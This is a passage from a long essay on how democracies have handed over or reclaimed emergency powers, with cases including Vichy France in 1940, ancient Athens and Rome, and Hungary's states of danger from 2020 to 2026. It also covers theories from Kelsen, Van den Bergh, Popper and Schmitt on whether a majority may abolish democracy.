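They also had reason to be afraid. After a military drill on 4 July, General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, said that the country must be cleaned of the people who had brought it to this point, and rumours of a coup spread. Laval spoke of labour camps. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where parliament was meeting, officially to protect it.

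Members had alternatives. *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes two. Thirty-eight senators, all veterans of the First World War, proposed that Pétain draft a constitution under the supervision of parliamentary committees, which would have kept the grant much closer to delegation. Another 27 members signed a declaration against dismantling the republic. Eighteen members, by contrast, had called for a "new authoritarian order".

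The one-paragraph bill gave the government full powers, under Pétain's authority and signature, to issue a new constitution guaranteeing "Work, Family and Fatherland". The nation was to ratify this constitution, and the assemblies it created were to apply it. The bill set no deadline for ratification and assigned nobody to supervise Pétain in the meantime. Members voted on it even though the constitution had barred any proposal to change the republican form of government since 1884.

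The bill passed by 569 votes to 80, with 20 abstentions. Another 178 of parliament's 847 members took no part, but if all of them had come to Vichy and voted no, the bill would still have passed by 569 to 258.

Sympathy for dictatorship explains some of these votes. Lacroix and his colleagues find that left-wing members were 32 percentage points more likely to vote no than right-wing members with otherwise similar characteristics, and centrists were 14 points more likely. But some members who voted yes left the hall in tears, and many belonged to parties that the study counts as pro-democratic. Voters had elected a left-wing majority to the lower house in 1936, and the pro-democratic parties had 535 members across parliament. Even if every member of the other parties had voted yes, more than 250 of the 569 votes in favour would still have come from those 535.

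Ermakoff's theory fits this vote well. Members voted at the same time, so nobody could wait to see what the others did, and the official record printed each member's choice. They had to guess the majority in advance. One cue was the previous day's vote, when only three deputies and one senator had opposed the principle of revising the constitution. That vote overstated Laval's support, because even some of his opponents wanted political change of some kind, but everybody had seen the result.

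A 2020 VoxEU column suggests that Laval's plan was a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. That would at least partly explain why legislators converged on a yes vote rather than a no vote. The government had a bill, a leader and a date for the vote, and its opponents no longer had the party organisations that might have made a no vote look equally likely.

### The eighty who refused

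Most research on the vote is about why so many members voted yes, but Lacroix and colleagues studied what distinguished the 80 who voted no. They suspected that family history played a part. They used a standard biographical dictionary of French members of parliament to identify those whose relatives had held political office before them, and matched this to the published votes. They classed a political family as pro-democratic if its founder had opposed one of France's earlier monarchies or empires, or had belonged to a party that supported the republic.

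| Family background | Took part | Voted no | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-democratic political family | 57 | 12 | 21.1% |
| Other political family | 51 | 4 | 7.8% |
| No political family | 561 | 64 | 11.4% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 9.6 percentage points. It rises to 15.1 points with controls for a member's age, education, occupation, war service, political orientation, home district and other factors. The 2019 version used a different statistical model and estimated the effect at 7.6 to 9.0 points.

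Two Corsican lawyers from roughly the same part of the political spectrum illustrate the result. Paul Giacobbi, whose father had been a republican senator, voted no and later joined the Resistance. François Piétri, whose forebears included two senators under Napoleon III, voted yes and became Pétain's ambassador in Madrid.

One proposed explanation is that families passed on democratic values, which time in parliament then weakened. Members of pro-democratic families who spoke often in debates were no more likely to vote no than anyone else. The effect of coming from such a family was stronger among members with long experience on a local council, or whose family's founder had belonged to a labour or farming association. This supports Ermakoff's view that members followed their colleagues, since those with more ties outside the chamber seem to have found it easier to vote independently. However,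 several of these comparisons are statistically weak.

The main result also rests on only about five or six votes. If the 57 members of pro-democratic families had voted no at the same rate as members without a political family, there would have been six or seven noes instead of twelve. After adjusting for political orientation, pro-democratic families can no longer be distinguished with confidence from other political families. Most members of pro-democratic families, 45 of the 57, did not vote no.

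The study also found that Freemasons, whom Pétain's supporters were attacking, were 12 percentage points more likely to vote no. Veterans of the First World War, who might have been expected to trust Pétain, were nearly five points more likely to vote no, and there was little sign that men who had served under him were any more loyal. In the 2019 version, members who had abstained more often in five votes on special powers for governments between 1937 and 1940 were also more likely to vote no in 1940. Members of pro-democratic families had not behaved differently from their colleagues in those earlier votes, so an observer in 1939 could not have identified them from their voting records.

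### Would voters do better?

Politicians who want to weaken an established democracy usually have to win an election first, so voters have a chance to stop them before the assembly can vote away its power. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether Americans would use that chance. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned parties, policies and backgrounds. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Graham and Svolik assigned these positions at random too, so the difference in support between candidates with and without them measures how much voters punished undemocratic positions.

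Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost, on average, 11.7 per cent of the vote. When candidates had the combinations of party and policy usual in real American elections, the loss fell to 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate had taken an undemocratic position. Democrats and Republicans were about equally unlikely to do this, and both punished the other party's candidates more readily than their own. Voters with moderate views and weak party loyalties punished undemocratic candidates the most.

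A loss of 3.5 per cent can decide a close race but does not threaten a candidate in a safe seat. Real voters might react more strongly to a plan to abolish elections than to the closing of some polling stations. They might also react less strongly than they do in a survey, where turning against their party has no consequences and nobody is watching. Graham and Svolik also looked for evidence from a real election. In May 2017 Greg Gianforte, a Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter on the eve of the poll, after many people had already voted by post. He still won the seat, and Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast the next day to see how much support he had lost because of the assault.

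## How have republics lent out absolute power and taken it back?

The votes of 1933 and 1940 had ancient predecessors. In 411 BC the citizens of Athens voted to end their democracy, and they regained it within about a year. The Romans gave one man, called a dictator, near-absolute power for a few months at a time, and for three centuries, as far as anyone knows, they always got it back. Then Sulla and Caesar, backed by armies, took the title for themselves. Political theorists have argued ever since about why the Roman arrangement worked for so long and whether a modern constitution could copy it.

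### Athens, 411 BC

In 413 BC, in the middle of a long war with Sparta, Athens lost a fleet and an army in Sicily. A group of oligarchs then argued that the king of Persia would be more willing to help the city if it gave up democracy. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a history from Aristotle's school translated in Livius' *Aristotle on the Oligarchic Coup*, says this argument was what really persuaded the majority. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the oligarchs also murdered people who spoke against them, and that nobody looked for the killers. Everyone else kept quiet, partly because they overestimated the number of conspirators.

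In Athens, any citizen could indict someone for proposing an illegal motion, and a jury could annul the motion and punish the proposer. The oligarchs removed this safeguard first. They called the assembly to Colonus, a little over a mile outside the city, where a drafting commission put forward a single motion that let anyone propose anything and set heavy penalties for indicting the proposer. The *Constitution of the Athenians* gives the penalty as death.

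Pisander, the oligarchs' main spokesman, then proposed abolishing the existing offices. Five presidents would choose a hundred men, each of whom would choose three more, and the resulting Four Hundred would govern "as they judged best". Thucydides reports that the assembly agreed without opposition. In 1933 the Reichstag likewise changed its attendance rules before it voted on the Enabling Act.

The meeting was not a fair sample of the citizens. Thousands of poorer citizens were away rowing the fleet at Samos, and many historians suspect that people without armour stayed away because the site was outside the walls and a Spartan army was in the countryside.

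On paper the new government had limits. A larger body, the Five Thousand, was to run the state only until the war ended, and the Four Hundred had no power to change the constitutional laws. But the Four Hundred could convene the Five Thousand "whenever they pleased", in Thucydides' words, and they never did. According to Livius' text, they selected the Five Thousand in name only.

The Four Hundred lasted about four months. The fleet refused to recognise them, their peace talks with Sparta failed, and then Athens lost a sea battle and almost all of Euboea, the island that supplied much of its food. The Athenians deposed the Four Hundred, handed the government to those who could afford military equipment, and soon afterwards restored full democracy. The Four Hundred fell because they had delivered neither Persian help nor peace and never controlled the navy, not because of the terms of the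 grant.

### The oath to kill tyrants

The restored democracy decreed that anyone who suppressed the democracy, or held public office after its suppression, became a public enemy whom any Athenian could kill with impunity. A text of the decree survives in a speech by the orator Andocides, which the online library Perseus has in English. Every citizen had to swear to kill such a person "by word and by deed, by my vote and by my hand". If a citizen died in the attempt, the others would look after his children.

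The clause about holding office covers the officials a usurper would need in order to govern. The oath also gave citizens some reason to expect that others would resist with them, because each had watched his whole district swear it. In 411 BC each citizen had kept quiet because he did not know what the others would do. The historian David Teegarden argues that the oath helped to mobilise resistance to the Thirty, a second oligarchy that the assembly voted in under Spartan pressure in 404. The Thirty executed some 1,500 people without trial before the democrats overthrew them in 403.

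Teegarden's argument depends on the decree being older than the Thirty, which is disputed. Harris (2015), in *The Authenticity of the Document at Andocides On the Mysteries 95-98*, argues that the surviving text is a forgery inserted into the speech. Its wording departs from the standard formulas of Athenian decrees, including four that survive on stone from the same year. The classicist Alan Sommerstein defends its authenticity. The decree certainly existed, since Demosthenes and Lycurgus both mention it and its oath. But without the document, the date of 410 BC looks weak, and Lycurgus places the decree after the fall of the Thirty. If it was passed in 410, it failed to prevent a second oligarchy within six years. If Lycurgus is right, no Athenian overthrew the democracy again for about eighty years after the decree, until a Macedonian general imposed a property qualification in 322 BC.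 Whichever date is right, the decree alone cannot explain those eighty years.

A less violent reform dealt more directly with what had gone wrong at Colonus. After 403 BC, as Andocides told his jury, no decree of the council or the assembly could override a law. New laws had to go through a separate board of sworn lawmakers. The assembly could therefore no longer suspend its own safeguards and vote away the constitution on the same day.

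In 336 BC, two years after Macedon defeated Athens in battle, the Athenians added a law proposed by Eucrates. It repeated the promise of immunity for anyone who killed a tyrant. Under the same law, members of the Areopagus, the city's most senior council, would lose their property and their rights as citizens if they continued to meet after the democracy was overthrown.

### How the Roman dictatorship worked

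Rome had two consuls, elected for a year, and each could block the other. When that arrangement seemed too slow, the Senate asked for a dictator but could not appoint one itself. One of the consuls named him, by custom at night and in silence, and an assembly then confirmed his power to command. Those who asked for a dictator, the consul who chose him and the man who received the power were normally all different.

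A consul named a Roman dictator for a stated task, usually fighting a war or putting down civil unrest. A dictator might also hold elections while the consuls were away, or hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall to end a plague. He had to resign when he finished the task, and within six months at the latest. Livy, the main Roman source, says that a consul named Lucius Manlius dictator in 363 BC to drive in the nail. Manlius started raising troops for a war instead, and the tribunes, the officials who protected ordinary citizens, forced him to resign.

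The consuls took orders from the dictator but stayed in office. The tribunes and the Senate, which controlled the money, also continued, so Rome already had a government when he resigned. A dictator could not normally take his army out of Italy. In terms of the five questions from the first section, the grant was deep but narrow, it had a fixed end date, and the Romans stayed in the habit of ruling themselves.

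The famous example is Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC left his farm, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. In 216 BC, after Hannibal had killed much of the Senate at Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the empty seats. He enrolled 177 new senators and resigned the same day.

### Sulla, Caesar and the abolition of 44 BC

Rome appointed no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. In domestic crises after 121 BC the Senate instead urged the consuls to see that the state came to no harm, a formula with no defined task and no end date.

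Sulla revived the title of dictator after winning a civil war. Both consuls were dead and his army held the city when a temporary head of state put a law to the people that made Sulla dictator "to write laws and set the state in order". The law set no time limit, approved everything he had already done and let him kill citizens without trial. He published lists of enemies, paid rewards for killing them, and stripped the tribunes of most of their powers. Nobody could have forced him to give up the office, but he resigned within about three years, to general surprise.

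According to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar said this showed that Sulla did not know his political ABC. The table compares Caesar's grants with the others.

| Holder | How he got the power | Task | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dictators | A consul named them at the Senate's request | One stated task | Six months |
| Sulla, 82 BC | A law, with his army in control of Rome | To write laws and set the state in order | None |
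| Caesar, 49–44 BC | Laws and decrees that his supporters carried | At first to hold elections, later general | Eleven days in office, then a year, ten years, life |
| Antony, Octavian and Lepidus, 43 BC | A law, with their armies in control of Rome | To set the state in order | Five years, later renewed |

After senators murdered Caesar in March 44 BC, the consul Mark Antony had a law passed that permanently abolished the dictatorship. According to the historian Appian, it banned proposing a dictator, voting for one or accepting the office, and let anyone kill an offender with impunity. The law was much like the Athenians' earlier remedy.

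Antony's abolition of the dictatorship lasted about a year and a half. In November 43 BC Antony, Caesar's heir Octavian and the general Lepidus had a tribune propose a law giving the three of them supreme power for five years. The tribune skipped the usual interval between publishing a bill and voting on it, and the law borrowed Sulla's phrase about setting the state in order but avoided the word "dictator". The three used their power to kill their enemies, including Cicero, who had publicly praised Antony for abolishing the dictatorship. In 22 BC a crowd begged Octavian, by then the emperor Augustus, to become dictator. He refused, as he already held the powers he needed under other titles.

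### Machiavelli, Rousseau and Schmitt

In his *Discourses on Livy* of the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli defended the dictatorship against the charge that it had led to Caesar's rule. He wrote that Caesar would have found another title without it, because people with power can easily get a title, while a title alone does not give them power. The events of 43 BC support him. He thought the office was safe because it was brief and limited to one danger, and because the dictator could not reduce the powers of the Senate, the consuls or the tribunes. He contrasted it with the ten men whom the Romans elected in 451 BC to write a code of laws. Rome suspended the consuls and tribunes while the ten were in office, and within two years the ten were refusing to leave.

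Machiavelli also thought a republic needs such an office. If its constitution does not provide for emergencies, its leaders will break the constitution to deal with them, and others will later cite the precedent for worse purposes.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted the case for dictatorship in *The Social Contract* (1762, Book IV, chapter 6), but he was stricter about lawmaking. He held that a dictator could suspend the laws but not make them. The people's power to legislate is suspended while he rules, and he has no share in it. Rousseau wanted a very short term that nobody could extend, so that the dictator would have time to deal with the emergency but not to think of other projects. An enabling act fails Rousseau's test because it transfers the power to make law.

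Carl Schmitt, who later praised Hitler's Enabling Act, supplied the modern terms for two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator is commissioned by the existing authorities to suspend parts of a constitution in order to save it, and his job ends when normal conditions return. A sovereign dictator sets out to replace the constitution and claims to act for the people's constituent power, their authority to make a constitution, until a new one is ready. Schmitt's main example of sovereign dictatorship was the French National Convention, which in 1793 shelved a constitution that voters had just approved and continued to govern.

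Cincinnatus was a commissarial dictator. Sulla held the same title, but his commission to "set the state in order" made him a sovereign one. The French vote of 1940 was openly sovereign, since it authorised Pétain to write a new constitution. The German Act of 1933 is harder to classify. Its title referred to relieving distress and it had a four-year limit, so it looked commissarial, but the cabinet used it to destroy the constitution under which it was passed. Schmitt's distinction depends on the purpose of the power, which the person asking for it has every reason to misrepresent to the assembly.

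### Doubts about the Roman model

The tidy accounts of the early Roman dictatorship come from writers who lived after it had ended. Livy wrote under Augustus, more than four centuries after Cincinnatus, and had reasons to imagine a time when great men gave power back. Stories such as Cincinnatus's sixteen-day dictatorship may be largely legend.

Other ancient writers were less admiring. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek contemporary of Livy, called the dictatorship an elective tyranny. In his account the Senate invented it to lend one man power over poor citizens, who were refusing to serve in the army until they got relief from their debts. A dictator could punish them with no right of appeal, unlike the consuls. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas argued in *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007) that later admirers of the office had neglected this hostile tradition.

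The Romans also departed from the usual rules for dictators well before Sulla. In 217 BC, with one consul dead and the other out of reach, an assembly chose the dictator itself and later gave his deputy equal power. The record of dictators giving up power makes the office look safer than it was, because many held it only briefly, to run an election or a ceremony, and had little power to give back.

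The dictators who commanded armies are the better evidence, and they also stepped down. But their soldiers were farmers who had been called up for a season and wanted to go home. Sulla's and Caesar's men had served under one general for years and depended on him for land when they left. Machiavelli recognized this and blamed long military commands for the end of Roman liberty. The six-month rule probably worked because a dictator who ignored it would have had few people to help him.

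### Ackerman's rising majorities

Modern constitutions have mostly kept the Roman idea of a temporary grant of power but dropped the fixed end date. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls the result an "exit problem". Constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and how, but include much less about how it ends, so governments renew it repeatedly.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring increasingly large majorities to extend emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week or so, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The first two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. He took the idea from South Africa's constitution, which requires a majority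 for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 per cent for later ones.

Suppose the government holds 110 seats in a 200-member parliament, the opposition holds the other 90, and the percentages apply to all members.

| Renewal | Share needed | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 101 | 0 |
| Second | 60% | 120 | 10 |
| Third | 70% | 140 | 30 |
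| Fourth and later | 80% | 160 | 50 |

Without opposition votes, this government loses its emergency powers after a little over two months. By the fourth renewal, any 41 members can end the emergency by missing the vote. Ackerman intended the government to have to keep persuading its critics to extend the emergency, whereas most systems require opponents to assemble a majority to stop it. Critics will be harder to persuade if the government has used its powers against them.

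But frightened legislators can produce very large majorities. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House of Representatives by 357 to 66, enough to meet Ackerman's highest threshold in both chambers. He relied on such unanimity fading within months, which it often does. In a long war, the threshold could also let a fifth of the members plus one withdraw powers that the country needed, or demand major concessions for their votes.

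### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

Hungary's constitution provides for a "state of danger", in which the government can override statutes by decree. Viktor Orbán's government declared one on 11 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Its decrees would have lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament agreed to extend them. On 30 March parliament passed a law, by 137 votes to 53, that approved these extensions in advance for as long as the government kept the state of danger in force. Parliament could withdraw its consent, but Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally held 133 of the 199 seats.

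An 80 per cent rule had been tested on a small scale a week earlier, when the government asked parliament to rush the bill through. Doing so required a four-fifths majority, and the opposition refused. This only delayed the law by a week, because parliament could still pass it on the ordinary timetable.

Ackerman's scheme would have made no difference to this first emergency. It would have required 100, 120, 140 and then 160 votes in the 199-seat house, so Orbán's 133 members could have kept the emergency in force through the 60 per cent stage, until about the middle of July. The government ended it in June. Gergely Gulyás, a minister, had promised that it would end sooner than in most of Europe, a remark that "did not age well", according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026).

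In November 2020 the government declared another state of danger, again because of the virus. On 25 May 2022, as that one was running out, it declared a third because of the war in Ukraine. Orbán had just won an election with 135 seats, five short of 70 per cent. Under Ackerman's rule the war emergency would have lapsed around the start of October 2022. Instead it lasted until 13 May 2026, so Orbán governed by decree for almost a full four-year term.

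Hungary also shows two ways around the rule. A government can let one emergency lapse and declare another on new grounds, so that the required vote drops back to a simple majority. It can also change the constitution if it has the votes. On 24 May 2022, the day before the declaration, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country. A Hungarian amendment needs two-thirds of all members, and Orbán had that majority. The same members could have deleted a 70 per cent threshold, so Ackerman's higher thresholds only offer protection if amending them is harder than meeting them.

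From late 2022 the government needed a two-thirds vote in parliament to prolong a state of danger. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that this rule did not restrain a government that already had a stable two-thirds majority, as eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) reports. Parliament approved the extension each time, most recently in the autumn of 2025 for 180 days, according to the news site DTEurope.

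The government used its powers for matters well beyond the war. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* lists decrees that stopped banks from removing cash machines, changed the rules on bankruptcy and gave the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. In 2025 the Constitutional Court dealt with 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped 15 because the government had meanwhile repealed the challenged rule.

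In February 2026 a decree went further and ordered judges to discontinue pending cases about a levy. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called this shocking, but also a symptom of the whole regime. On 6 May, more than three weeks after Orbán had lost an election, the Constitutional Court annulled the parts of the decree that concerned the courts.

Hungarians took the power back in that election, on 12 April 2026. The winner, Péter Magyar of the Tisza party, then asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May. He said that some 160 emergency decrees were still in force and that letting them all lapse on the same day would cause legal chaos. The government declined, so on 9 May, at its first sitting, the new parliament turned the decrees into statutes, including a cap on fuel prices and a payment holiday for farmers. The state of danger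 ended four days later.

Hungarian voters could still remove the government after the March law, and eventually did, so critics in 2020 were wrong on the main point when they compared it to Hitler's Enabling Act. By the definitions used here, parliament had delegated its power and then hardly supervised how it was used. Decrees that were supposed to be temporary are now ordinary law, and the new majority has come to favor fast lawmaking. According to the European Commission, parliament in June raised the number of bills it may pass by its fastest procedure from four to ten per half-year, until the end of 2026.

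Hungary also still has some emergency rule, under a separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration" that has been in force since 2016. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it until 31 December. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026), the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

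## May a democracy forbid its own abolition?

The Athenians swore to kill anyone who overthrew their democracy, and Mark Antony's law of 44 BC banned even proposing a dictator. Modern democracies use milder means, such as banning parties or protecting elections from constitutional amendment. But if the people rule, it is not obvious what gives anyone the right to forbid them to stop ruling.

George van den Bergh, a Dutch constitutional lawyer, pointed out in 1936 that a state may plainly defend itself against people who try to overthrow it by force. The hard case, he said, is a party that breaks no law, wins a majority and uses it to end elections.

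### Kelsen's case for letting the majority decide

Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's democratic constitution of 1920, gave the best-known argument for letting a majority end democracy. He made it in his 1932 essay "Verteidigung der Demokratie" ("Defence of Democracy"). Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) connect it to his wider theory in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*. The argument has four steps.

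1. Nobody can prove that one political aim is absolutely right, so the state must give every political opinion equal regard.
2. People still need common laws, and some of them will always live under laws they oppose. Majority rule keeps their number as small as possible.
3. Whether to have a democracy is itself a political question, on which people hold different opinions.
4. So the majority may decide that question too, and a state that overrules the majority has stopped being a democracy.

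Kelsen was pessimistic about democracy's survival. He called it the form of government that "defends itself the least against its adversaries", and he told democrats to stay faithful to their flag even on a sinking ship. The National Socialists drove him from his professorship the following year, but he was still making the argument in the 1950s. He thought a democracy could punish the use of force. He admitted that it could be hard to distinguish spreading ideas from preparing a coup, and he offered no method for doing so.

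The first step is the weakest. In *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, Lagerspetz finds that Kelsen used "relativism" for several different claims. If political convictions only express feelings, nothing follows from them, including a duty of tolerance. If Kelsen meant that any judgement may be mistaken, the judgement that democracy is better than dictatorship may be mistaken too. The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch had shared Kelsen's view, but in 1934 he partly changed his mind and came to think that a democracy should not tolerate opinions that claimed to be absolute or broke the rules of democracy.

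The second step does not depend on relativism, but it poses a problem for Kelsen's conclusion. If a law is legitimate because most people support it, there must be a way to find out whether most people still do. That requires free votes, a legal opposition and the power to repeal the law. According to Lagerspetz, Kelsen accepted all this and concluded that dictatorship is incompatible with majority rule even when a majority sets it up.

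Kelsen thought that democrats could not stop a majority from creating a dictatorship without becoming undemocratic themselves, even though the dictatorship would not be democratic either. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who does not share Kelsen's scepticism, advises sceptics about militant democracy to start from this argument. But democrats can stop a majority in different ways. A government that cancels an election to keep fascists out is ruling without consent, whereas a constitution that lets fascists win office, raise tariffs and rewrite the school curriculum, but not cancel the next election, leaves the majority in charge of almost everything.

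### Democracy as self-correction

Van den Bergh had once agreed with Kelsen, but in his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam he explained why he no longer did. *The Foundations of Militant Democracy* (Cliteur and Rijpkema, 2012) reconstructs his reasoning. In a democracy, the people who make the decisions also live with the results, and they can reverse a decision that turns out badly by, for example, repealing a ruinous tax or voting out an incompetent leader. The decision to abolish democracy is different because it removes the means of reversing it. Van den Bergh concluded that a democracy may treat every political belief equally except the belief that democracy should end. Karl Loewenstein, who coined the term "militant democracy" in the same years, offered no comparable justification.

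*Weerbare democratie* (Rijpkema 2015), a Dutch thesis on militant democracy, identifies three requirements for self-correction. Regular free elections let voters judge what the government has done, competing parties give them alternatives, and free speech lets anybody point out a mistake or suggest a remedy. Rijpkema would let a state act against a party only if the party threatens one of these. Van den Bergh had also suggested a broader test, under which parties would have to accept certain moral and legal principles before taking part in politics. Rijpkema rejects it because broader grounds for a ban are easier to abuse.

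An obvious objection is that democracies often make irreversible decisions, such as going to war, executing prisoners and draining wetlands. Van den Bergh can answer that voters who regret a war cannot bring back the dead, but they can still dismiss the people who started it and decide what happens next.

Abolition is not always permanent, as Athens and Newfoundland showed. Newfoundland's recovery was peaceful, so even Rijpkema's narrower claim that a people can never peacefully repair the decision is too strong. More accurately, the people no longer have a procedure of their own for reversing the decision and have to rely on force, luck or the goodwill of whoever rules them.

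Lagerspetz raises the deeper problem that if decisions must stay open because people make mistakes, then the decision to be a democracy should stay open too. An unamendable rule prevents people from correcting that decision. One possible reply is that wrongly giving up democracy is the worse mistake, because a people cannot undo it by its own vote. If it wrongly keeps democracy, it can still elect a strong leader, give him wide powers and re-elect him for as long as it likes. That is a good reason for caution, though it will not persuade someone who thinks elections themselves are the problem.

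Lagerspetz therefore looks for an argument that does not depend on human error, and finds it in Kelsen's idea that majority rule gives people the most freedom. Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal and nobody knows how anyone will vote. The 32 possible combinations of votes are all equally likely. The table shows how often the outcome matches any one person's vote.

| Who decides | Combinations in which a given voter gets their way |
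|---|---|
| Any three of the five can pass it | 22 of 32 (68.8%) |
| Any four of the five can pass it | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| All five must agree | 17 of 32 (53.1%) |
| One of the others decides alone | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The political scientist Douglas Rae proved in 1969 that, under these conditions, simple majority rule always gives each voter the best odds. Lagerspetz compares this with dictatorship, where a voter in a large country will almost certainly not be the dictator and can expect to agree with him half the time. Any chance of a dictatorship therefore lowers the voter's odds, so a system is freer if the majority cannot abolish majority rule.

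On these assumptions, the advantage is tiny in a large country. With a million and one voters, majority rule gives each of them a 50.04 per cent chance of getting their way, hardly better than under a dictator. The gap is wider when opinions cluster, as they usually do. If people divide 60 to 40, majority rule satisfies 60 per cent, while a dictator picked at random would satisfy 52 per cent on average. But if the same 40 per cent lose every time, they might reasonably prefer a dictator from their own group. Lagerspetz considers permanent minorities the one serious problem for Kelsen's account of majority rule.

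### Rights that the majority does not own

Another argument starts from every adult citizen's right to an equal vote, which citizens may choose not to use but which others may not take away. A majority has authority only because it comes out of a procedure in which everyone had that right. When a majority abolishes voting, it uses this authority to take the right away from other people.

Cliteur and Rijpkema explain why it is misleading to describe the abolition of democracy by vote as suicide, as people often do. A majority that ends democracy decides for the minority and for future generations as well as for itself.

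One objection is that majorities already make many decisions about political rights, such as the voting age, whether prisoners may vote and which electoral system to use. If majorities could not decide anything about political rights, judges would have to make these decisions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens disagree in good faith about what their rights are, and that a vote in which everyone counts equally is the fairest way to settle the disagreement. His objection does not defeat the narrower claim that a legislature may settle the details of an equal right to vote but may not cancel the right.

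The argument from individual rights also seems to protect anti-democrats. When a state bans a party, it takes political rights from the party's members, and the majority has no more claim to those rights than to anyone else's. Vinx (2020), in *Democratic equality and militant democracy*, replies that people owe political equality only to those willing to return it, since others could otherwise abuse our respect for their rights to enslave us. This reply is more convincing when applied to a party's leaders than to its voters, many of whom may have been thinking about rents or wages. Defending an eternity clause does not require Vinx's reply, because the clause leaves everyone's vote in place and limits everyone equally.

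### Popper's paradox

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the idea of unlimited majority rule was confused. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined someone who believes that the majority should always rule and that democrats should oppose every other kind of government. If the majority votes for a tyrant, this person has to accept him because the majority chose him, and oppose him because tyranny is not majority rule. Popper called this the paradox of democracy and traced it back to Plato.

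His solution was to define democracy as a set of institutions, above all general elections, that let people remove their rulers without bloodshed, rather than as majority rule. On this view, a democrat accepts the results of votes to keep those institutions working. If a majority votes to destroy them, the democrat can resist without contradicting himself.

Kelsen can escape the paradox, however, by accepting only half of what Popper's imaginary democrat believes. He can say that the majority should decide and that democrats have lost once it chooses a tyrant. That position is bleak but not contradictory. The paradox shows that the democrat's two beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

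In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of full power that a parliament might have, and the distinction applies equally well to voters. In the first kind, every majority has full power, so today's majority cannot take that power away from tomorrow's. In the second, a majority can give away the power itself, but only once. Kelsen's conclusion depends on the second kind. Yet if laws are legitimate because people currently support them, as he believed, it is hard to see why one day's majority should count for more than all the later ones.

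Popper's better-known paradox of tolerance is that a society that tolerates even the intolerant without limit may find that they destroy tolerance. Popper did not want to silence them as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he thought society should keep the right to use force against people who refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols. His theory of tolerance therefore gives little guidance on Van den Bergh's hard case, a party that argues politely and obeys the law until it wins.

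### Schmitt's closed door

In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), Carl Schmitt described how a party could use legal means to abolish democracy. The losers of a vote, he argued, have a reason to obey laws they hate only if they have an equal chance of winning the next one. But until then the winners hold the state's legal powers. They interpret vague terms such as "public order", and citizens have to obey their orders at once, even if a court may later overturn them. A party with 51 per cent could use these advantages to outlaw the other 49 per cent and so prevent them from gaining power legally, as it had.

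In 1928 Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote openly that the National Socialists were entering the Reichstag to arm themselves with democracy's own weapons. If democracy was foolish enough to pay its enemies' salaries and train fares, he added, that was its own problem. In 1933 Hitler's cabinet banned every party except the National Socialists.

Schmitt's reasoning suggests that a democracy may deny an equal chance to a party that would deny it to others. But in practice the government will often decide which parties those are, and if it wrongly excludes a rival, it denies that equal chance itself. Schmitt took this difficulty as evidence that parliamentary government could not save itself. He looked to a strong president instead, and in 1933 he joined the Nazi Party, which denied its rivals an equal chance.

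### Four votes

The arguments lead to the same answer in some cases and different answers in others. Van den Bergh and Popper share the table's column for removable rulers because they reach the same results.

| Vote | Majority decides (Kelsen) | Rulers stay removable | Equal rights of each citizen | Equal chance (Schmitt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens make one person ruler for life | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed at first | Allowed at first |
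| A majority suspends elections for five years | Allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 51 per cent abolish elections for good | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A majority joins a democratic federation | Allowed | Allowed, with a doubt | Allowed | Allowed |

Kelsen's position is most attractive when the vote is unanimous, because there is no outvoted minority to protect. That remains true only until some voters change their minds or their children grow up. Van den Bergh would object even to a unanimous vote, because a whole people can be wrong. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery.

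An end date protects democracy only if the institutions that can enforce it survive. The British parliament elected in 1935 extended its own term a year at a time during the Second World War, and voters did not elect another until 1945. Few people would call this the abolition of democracy, because Britain kept its opposition parties, courts and much of its free press. Hitler's Enabling Act had a four-year limit, but by the time it expired, no institution was left that could enforce it.

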